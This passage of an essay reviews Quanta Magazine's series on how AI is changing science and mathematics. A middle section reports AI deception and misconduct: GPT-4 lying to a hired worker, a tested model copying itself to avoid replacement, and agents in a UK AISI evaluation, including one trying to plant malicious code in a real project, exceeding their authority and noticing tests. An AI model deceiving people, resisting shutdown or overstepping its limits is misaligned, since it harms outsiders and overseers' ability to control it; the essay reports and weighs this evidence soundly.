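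They also warn that text from the internet overrepresents young people and rich countries, that developers collect more of it than they can document, and that readers mistake fluent output for meaningful statements. They recommend that developers weigh the costs before building a model and collect only as much data as they can document.

Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India welcomed some of this, because the field had neglected all but about five languages. But she told Quanta Magazine that she disliked how researchers took sides for or against the paper, and she left Twitter because of the stress. Julie Kallini, then an undergraduate at Princeton, saw professors she admired on opposite sides.

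### What the field believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey from May to June 2022 that asked language researchers whether they agreed with disputed statements and how many others they thought would agree. Of the 480 people who finished, the analysis covers the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers in the field's main venues.

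| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% |
| Some important problems will require representations based on linguistic theory | 50% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% |
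| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 74% |
| AI could plausibly bring change this century on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 73% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% |

Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree with the scaling statement. This was the least accurate guess in the survey. People who doubted that scale was enough evidently greatly underestimated how many others shared their doubt.

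The respondents were about 5% of the eligible researchers, and Americans were overrepresented. In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe, so a more representative sample might well have been more sceptical than the even split reported.

Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, told Quanta that the survey showed him the field's factions, including a "completely crazy side" that expected scaling to produce general intelligence. He dismissed that side until ChatGPT appeared. Yet a majority of respondents already saw large models as a significant step toward general intelligence. The oral history quotes Michael and Bowman about the survey but does not mention that they helped write it.

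### After 30 November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after the survey closed. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. McCoy said that rivals often overtake a single project, but ChatGPT overtook whole types of research. A week after the release, someone at a leading NLP conference asked whether that conference would be the last. The 17% who had backed scaling looked far-sighted, although OpenAI had also used human feedback to train ChatGPT for conversation.

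Doctoral students who had started their dissertations were affected most. Many changed direction sharply, and some formed support groups. Dugan knew nobody who quit, but he saw "quiet quitting", and one of Mooney's students considered leaving for industry. At Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, Nazneen Rajani's manager told her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that everyone remaining would work on building or tuning models. At Princeton, a student handed Christiane Fellbaum a paper with her name on it and asked her to explain it. She leafed through it without suspicion until he burst out laughing and told her ChatGPT had written it.

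Computing costs and secrecy then determined what academics could study. Beltagy compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, an expensive machine that a field must build to keep advancing. His institute released an open model, OLMo, in 2024. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that newcomers need less theory than before, because so much research now consists of prodding models, but they need far more computing power. McCoy thinks researchers should study systems whose training data they can inspect. Most don't, and he says this has made them "LLM-ologists" more than scientists. Pavlick admits that this describes her, but she sees no way to understand language without explaining what language models do.

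Company money also affected the debate. Yejin Choi, now at Stanford, showed in late 2023 that the then-latest GPT models became very bad at multiplication once the numbers had three or four digits, a weakness later models have overcome. Some people reacted as if she had "hurt their baby". Tal Linzen of New York University, who also works for Google, finds it confusing to pretend a conversation is scientific when some participants have a stake in a hugely valuable company.

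Some researchers also benefited. Rajani helped reproduce ChatGPT in open source, which led to funding for her start-up. Bali found a new research problem in making models work for Indian users. A literal Hindi translation of a maths question about sharing a key lime pie is little use to people who have never heard of the dessert. Linguists can now test questions that were once mostly philosophical. McCoy considers this a paradigm shift, a change in the basic assumptions of a science.

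Pavlus ends by asking whether language models were such a shift. Potts thinks so, because researchers have stopped asking questions they once considered central. He used to work on classifying sentences as positive or negative, but the field now concentrates on generating text. Rogers disagrees. She says that since about 2013 researchers have trained systems on large amounts of text, hoping that what the systems learn will transfer to other tasks, and that ChatGPT follows the same principle. McCoy also sees continuity, since people still apply a neural network to a data set and see what happens.

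Potts and Rogers can both be right, because he is describing the questions researchers ask and she is describing a method. Bender sees an enormous move towards chatbots and believes it is a dead end. Her view has failed as a forecast of what such systems could do, but it is still unclear whether they will help to explain human language.

### Where the series finds danger

Most of the harm described in the oral history is to researchers, and the series as a whole has a similar emphasis. The Simons Foundation announced it as a series about how AI changes what it means to do science and to be a scientist. The articles in the third part discuss concerns about creativity, funding and rigour.

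Harm to other people comes up mainly in passing. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper mentions climate damage and prejudice. Rajani recalls that GPT-3 answered no when she asked whether women should be allowed to vote. Michael says he is now an alignment researcher, someone who works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Bowman also works on AI safety, although the article gives only his job title at Anthropic. Neither explains in the article what dangers led him to this work. Pavlus mentions three of the survey's statements, including the one about revolutionary social change, but leaves out the one about catastrophe, which more than a third of respondents agreed with.

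Quanta Magazine's glossary has no entry for alignment, safety or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps). Its examples of harm are mostly faults in a model's data or output. Under "bias", Pavlus notes that an image generator tended to draw chief executives as light-skinned men. He also mentions AI's energy use and that models can deteriorate when developers train them too heavily on AI-generated data. The missing entry for agents dates the glossary most, since the incidents that now worry safety researchers often involve them.

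Scientists had the most freedom to raise other risks on the closing page of predictions, because Quanta Magazine's question about the next five to ten years was not limited to science. In the introduction, Quanta calls the question "impossible" because people reimagine this future almost daily, and thanks the experts for sharing their fears as well as their hopes. It also says that some had already changed their experiments, collaborations or research questions because of AI.

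### Frightening stories and a real incident

Quanta has since taken up risk more directly. Its *Large language models* page lists a December 2025 article on a mathematical argument that the filters on chatbots can never be completely safe. In an April 2026 essay for the magazine, *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, Amanda Gefter argues that popular accounts of scheming machines leave out what the human testers did.

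In one such story, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television, GPT-4 hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied that it had a vision impairment. Gefter read the transcripts and found that the testers had told GPT-4 to hire someone and had supplied an account, a false name and a credit card. They also dealt with the worker on its behalf and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 did invent the impairment, which Gefter attributes to its training to produce plausible text.

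Her second example is Geoffrey Hinton's account of a chatbot that copied itself to another server to avoid being replaced. Transcripts from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, show that the testers had told the model to promote renewable energy "at all cost" and had given it an email that explained the company's plan to shut it down and how it might copy itself. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a passage in an Anthropic report. He added that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set its own subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve what people ask of it.

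Gefter put this to two critics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replied that a person asked for a cup of coffee does not start gathering all the world's resources. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo said that a machine would care about surviving only if it had something like a living body that it had to maintain constantly. Survival would then be its main goal, not a subgoal.

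Di Paolo's answer doesn't refute Hinton's argument, because a program can act to prevent its own shutdown without caring whether it exists. In Apollo's test, nobody gave the model survival as a goal, so its behaviour fits Hinton's prediction. But the extreme instructions and the helpful email make the test weak evidence about ordinary use.

Gefter concluded that we have no reason to fear that AI will develop a will to live and trick or destroy people to avoid shutdown, unless people tell it to. Some evidence from that month supported her. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models.

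Three months later AISI had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff were testing the hacking skills of agents that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the technical paper, which reports that 122 attempts produced 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

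In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to solve its task by getting malicious code into a real software project, and created an account to win over the project's maintainer. The attempts failed and caused no known harm. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that models from both companies were involved, and that AISI believes the case points to "a shift in the risk landscape". AISI reasoned that harm can now come from agents that exceed their authority, as well as from people who misuse them.

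The incident does not refute Gefter's main claim, since nothing in it suggests a will to live, but it does show that her reassurance is too narrow. The testers set a hacking task, but nobody told the agents to go after outsiders. The case better fits Mitchell's warning in the same essay that systems with access to the real world could do catastrophic damage even if they are only playing a role.

The testing conditions were unusually permissive, so 19 in 122 is a poor guide to how often this would happen in normal use. The technical paper also left open whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. In an October follow-up, AISI found that telling the model they were real did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also mentioned more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

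## AI that proposes research questions and proves theorems

The last part of the series, Output, is about what will be left for researchers if AI takes over the work they value most. For many scientists that work is having ideas, which Gregory Barber writes about, and for mathematicians it is proving theorems, which Jordana Cepelewicz covers.

### Recipes for experiments

In 2014, Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in quantum physics at the University of Vienna, had spent months at a blackboard with his colleagues, trying to arrange lasers, crystals and mirrors to observe a particular quantum state. After reading about an IBM program that invented recipes, Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that treated laboratory parts as ingredients. He left it running overnight, and by morning it had proposed a design.

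His supervisor Anton Zeilinger, who later won a Nobel Prize, liked it. The design was asymmetric although the state the group wanted was symmetric, and Zeilinger suspected that a bias had kept them from finding it. The experiment took another four years, and it worked. Robert Fickler, who worked on it with Krenn, credits Melvin with speed more than insight. He told Barber that the group could have come up with the design but didn't.

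The IBM program relied on the idea that creativity can be calculated. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, explain that it scored each dish for usefulness and novelty. Usefulness came from data on which flavours people find pleasant. Novelty was "Bayesian surprise", the amount by which a new dish changes the program's beliefs about what recipes are like:

surprise = Σ p(h | d) log₂ [ p(h | d) / p(h) ]

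Here p(h) is the probability of a hypothesis *h* before the program sees the dish *d*, and p(h | d) is the probability afterwards. If two hypotheses start at 50% each and a dish moves them to 90% and 10%, the surprise is about 0.53 bits. A dish that leaves both at 50% scores zero, however unusual it is.

Krenn has no such formula for a good scientific idea. To collect evidence, he trained an AI system on millions of papers and had it suggest personalised projects to more than 100 research group leaders in Germany's Max Planck Society. Most of the ideas scored 1 on a scale of 1 to 5, but about a quarter scored 4 or 5. Krenn was pleased, and doubted he could produce so many interesting ideas himself. The scores measure only how much an idea appealed to an expert, since nobody had to carry it out. Krenn and Champion now have ratings for more than 4,000 ideas but still cannot explain what makes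 one interesting.

Google's "AI co-scientist" consists of several AI agents that propose answers to a research question, debate them and rank them. José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa, microbiologists at Imperial College London, gave it a harder test. They asked it how a type of virus spreads its genetic information, which they had already discovered in the laboratory but had not published. The system gave them their own hypothesis, along with a number of weak suggestions. Costa concluded that habit had kept him from seeing something fairly obvious.

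They could not have found the answer in a published paper, so the result is impressive. But it was a single question, and its authors already knew which suggestion to pick out. Other scientists would have had to test the weak suggestions as well. Penadés also noted that people had supplied the question, which he considers the most valuable part, and he did not know whether a machine could ask a very good one. The test therefore doesn't settle the question in Barber's title, *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*

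### Two objections

Ana Bastos, an Earth systems scientist at Leipzig University, refused to take part in Krenn's survey. She wrote to him that more ideas would solve none of science's current problems and would probably make science less disruptive, less human and less diverse. Bastos uses machine learning herself, but she was alarmed by a colleague who expected AI to solve climate modelling within five years, so that they could throw physics "in the trash bin". AI weather models tend to underestimate extreme events, she said, and they learn from an atmosphere that is changing. Long-term climate data are also much scarcer than weather data.

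She had also noticed that work using AI wins grants and gets into journals more easily, and she wondered what was losing out. This is one scientist's impression, and Barber gives no figures on it.

Jennifer Listgarten, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is keen on using AI to speed up research. But she objects to the belief that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, shows what AI will do in every field. AlphaFold learned from decades of carefully labelled experiments that had cost about $20 billion. Few fields have comparable data, and she expected shortcuts, such as training on AI-generated data or relying on general language models, to disappoint.

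Mathematics has since become an exception. General language models have produced major results there, partly because a computer can check a proof without an experiment. Listgarten's argument is stronger in biology, where researchers still have to test a plausible hypothesis in the laboratory.

### The withdrawn study

Barber's main evidence about AI's effect on working scientists was a paper that Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted online in November 2024. It described a company that had given more than 1,000 researchers a generative AI tool for inventing materials. The company supposedly introduced the tool in waves, so the researchers still waiting for it served as a control group.

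According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, obtained 39% more patents and created 17% more products. The most productive tenth increased their output by 81%, probably because they could tell which of the tool's ideas to discard. But more than 80% of the scientists who used it became less satisfied with their jobs. Toner-Rodgers suggested they had lost the most creative part of their work, and quoted one scientist who felt much of their education was now worthless.

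On 16 May 2025, just over two weeks after Quanta published the article, MIT disowned the paper. After an internal review, the university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and wanted the research withdrawn from public discourse. Three days later, Quanta added its editor's notes and six asterisks to Barber's otherwise unchanged text.

This is an open way to correct an article, because readers can see exactly what Quanta first published, but they have to work out for themselves which conclusions depended on the study. Without it, the article loses its only controlled comparison and its evidence that idea-generating AI raises output, helps the best scientists most and makes people unhappy. Listgarten had suggested that the scientists were unhappy because they had lost their autonomy, joking that graduate students work best on an idea they believe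 is their own. She may be right about people in general, but nobody can now rely on the finding she was explaining. Barber's warning against forcing such tools on researchers rests on the same finding.

The cases of Melvin, the idea survey and the co-scientist don't depend on the study, and neither do Bastos's objections or Listgarten's point about data. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, had compared the company's researchers with his own colleagues. That comparison fails, but his account of his own field still stands. He said AlphaFold did not reveal how proteins function but gave researchers a head start, and he thought satisfaction was "way up". Without the study, there are good cases but no measurement of how AI affects scientists' productivity or morale.

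### Answers that nobody understands

Krenn told Barber that he could not easily see how such programs would produce a paradigm shift, though he was optimistic. By 2026 he was also concerned with understanding. He and Champion imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every experiment in particle physics, and argue that scientists would still want to know how it did so. They start from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's definition, which says that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without doing exact calculations.

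Krenn needed such a definition because his programs' designs often took weeks to understand. In 2021 his group introduced Theseus, which represents an optical experiment as a graph of points and lines and removes whatever the design doesn't need. In one case the researchers immediately saw why a solution for producing entangled particles worked and could extend it to more complex quantum states, which meant they had understood it by de Regt's test.

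Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale University, sees the fastest change in theoretical particle physics, where language models greatly speed up calculations. In Quanta's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures*, she says a new undergraduate in her group might once have needed five months to make a meaningful plot. AI could shorten that and leave students more time to learn which questions are interesting. But she considers it risky for beginners to use a model as a "thought partner", because they may not notice when it goes wrong.

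Demers is leading work on an AI policy statement for the American Physical Society, expected around spring 2027. Her colleagues agree most strongly that physicists are responsible for everything they publish under their names. They disagree about how much of a model's workings physicists must understand. Demers has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, partly because such models don't properly credit the writing they were trained on. Her group nevertheless has funding to try out AI agents on a particle physics experiment.

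### From algebra to Lean

Cepelewicz's Quanta Magazine article relates mathematicians' worries about AI to a much older dispute over algebra. In 1637 René Descartes showed how to write curves as equations, such as x² + y² = r² for a circle. Isaac Newton found algebraic methods "so tedious and entangled as to produce nausea" and claimed that people who used them could not really understand what they were doing. He held back his work on calculus until he could present it geometrically. Later mathematicians studied algebra for its own sake, and modern mathematics grew out of that work.

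When the article appeared, no AI system could produce research proofs from start to finish. Researchers expected to first hand over lemmas, the minor statements that make up a larger proof. Proving one can take hours or weeks, even when everyone believes it. AI would write these proofs, and a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every logical step of a proof written as code, would catch the errors. Heather Macbeth of Imperial College London had found that Lean's automated procedures, called tactics, let mathematicians leave out routine calculation and concentrate on the main ideas.

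Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto foresaw "some kind of divorce between rigor on the paper and rigor in your head". He expected to grasp a proof as a whole without knowing every detail, and to have to get used to that feeling. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal was more worried, because his understanding comes from working through the details.

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, had tried a different way of working in late 2024. His project concerned magmas, which are sets with a rule ∘ for combining any two elements into a third. He listed thousands of laws that such a rule might obey and asked which laws imply which others. Addition obeys x ∘ y = y ∘ x but not x ∘ x = x, since 1 + 1 = 2, and this one counterexample proves that the first law does not imply the second. The law x ∘ y = x does imply x ∘ x = x, as replacing y with x shows. A list of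 n laws raises n(n − 1) such questions, so the project's list of about 4,700 laws raised 22 million.

More than 50 people, many of them amateurs, settled nearly all of these within a couple of months, some with AI and some by hand. Proof checkers suit this kind of work because, as Hartnett writes in *The Proof in the Code*, people can solve a problem in small pieces and reassemble them, confident that each is correct. Tao expected AI to roughly survey millions of problems and people to decide which deserved closer attention.

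Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued that mathematicians will care less about problems that become easy to solve. Mark Kisin of Harvard University compared the future profession to an English department, whose members mostly study literature instead of writing it. He thought this change was 10 to 100 years away. Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University found it hard to imagine anyone but humans guiding the direction of mathematics.

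### Nineteen months later

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and mathematicians began trying them on research. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles, used ChatGPT that October on a problem from 1983. Yurii Nesterov had devised a faster way to find the lowest point of a function by using momentum from earlier steps, but nobody had proved that the method always settles at that point. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful parts. Ryu checked each one and fed the correct steps back to ChatGPT. He had a proof of a simplified case after about 12 hours of work and the full result a few days later.

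Tao's idea of surveying many problems at once also worked. He and three colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs by a process resembling evolution, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result for 23 and matched it for 36. But in the April 2026 article, Tao compared AI systems to jumping robots that could clear a low wall but were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math".

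Within weeks that looked too cautious. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. A week later, people used the model's techniques to solve a separate problem, a development that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, speaking in Quanta's *Live from ICM 2026*, especially liked. In September, 10,000 OpenAI agents resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *Transformation*, the weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI that Quanta began that month, Kakaes admits that he expected AI's impact to be limited when he started reporting on the subject in autumn 2025.

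The next problem was the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. This function begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to complex values of *s*. The hypothesis states that, apart from the negative even numbers, every *s* at which the function equals zero has real part ½. If true, it would limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude tried to solve the problem that summer and failed, but made progress on a related one.

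On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he published 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several proof checkers had confirmed every step. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a solution in 2035.

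Litt had said in Cepelewicz's article that if a language model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and explain the proof to him, he would happily learn it. The proof arrived less than 19 months later, but without the explanation. Specialists could make no sense of Alpöge's short outline, and one told Quanta Magazine, in *Transformation*, that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Litt had expected mathematicians to grasp the idea of a proof while machines dealt with the details, but in this case machines checked the details before other mathematicians understood the idea. Mathematicians have since begun to understand the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes a talk Thorne gave on 1 December to hundreds of mathematicians in a crowded Cambridge lecture theatre.

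The critics Kisin predicted have also appeared much sooner than he expected. In August Alpöge used Claude to answer a question from 1947 about whether a six-dimensional sphere can have a "complex structure", a consistent way of describing each small patch with complex numbers. One geometer complained to Kakaes that the nearly 100-page paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago then wrote a note that streamlined and clarified the argument.

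Riehl's view has been tested less, because people posed all these famous problems. In the closest case, five mathematicians working on a problem about shuffling cards asked AlphaEvolve for examples that made a certain quantity large. They noticed that its program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of two, which led them to discover higher-dimensional cubes that nobody had known were there. The mathematicians, not AlphaEvolve, recognised why its examples mattered.

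### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026 Tao (2026) announced "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", a joint declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. The signatories accept that AI has solved important open problems, but they object to companies using solutions as the measure of progress. *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), sets out their argument. Solving a famous problem used to be a good sign of increased understanding because it usually required a new idea, which others then simplified until students could learn it. When companies compete to produce solutions quickly, they can solve more problems without increasing understanding. The medallists also object to rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work.

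More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicts that the objections will seem weaker over time. He argues that standards of understanding and proof have always changed, from geometry to symbols to computer-assisted proofs, and that some human proofs already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb.

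This is much the same history that Cepelewicz tells, and it weakens any claim that a proof must fit in one person's head. It answers the complaint about speed less well. Mathematicians had generations to absorb algebra, and they spent decades on the enormous human proof that classifies the finite simple groups, learning the subject as they built it, but they had no such time with the Riemann proof.

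How much a mathematician stands to lose from AI depends partly on what drew them to the subject. Litt mostly wants to know what is true and why. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he worries that the field is in jeopardy.

The medallists are also concerned about students, who develop research skills by working on problems that AI can now solve for them. Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame told Quanta that he can no longer assign much homework, because AI writes a large part of what students hand in. Granville's fear of losing touch with the details therefore applies most to people who have not yet learned them. Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, also worries most about younger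 mathematicians, but because of science funding. He told the July congress that AI was serving as a pretext for cuts, which had already begun.
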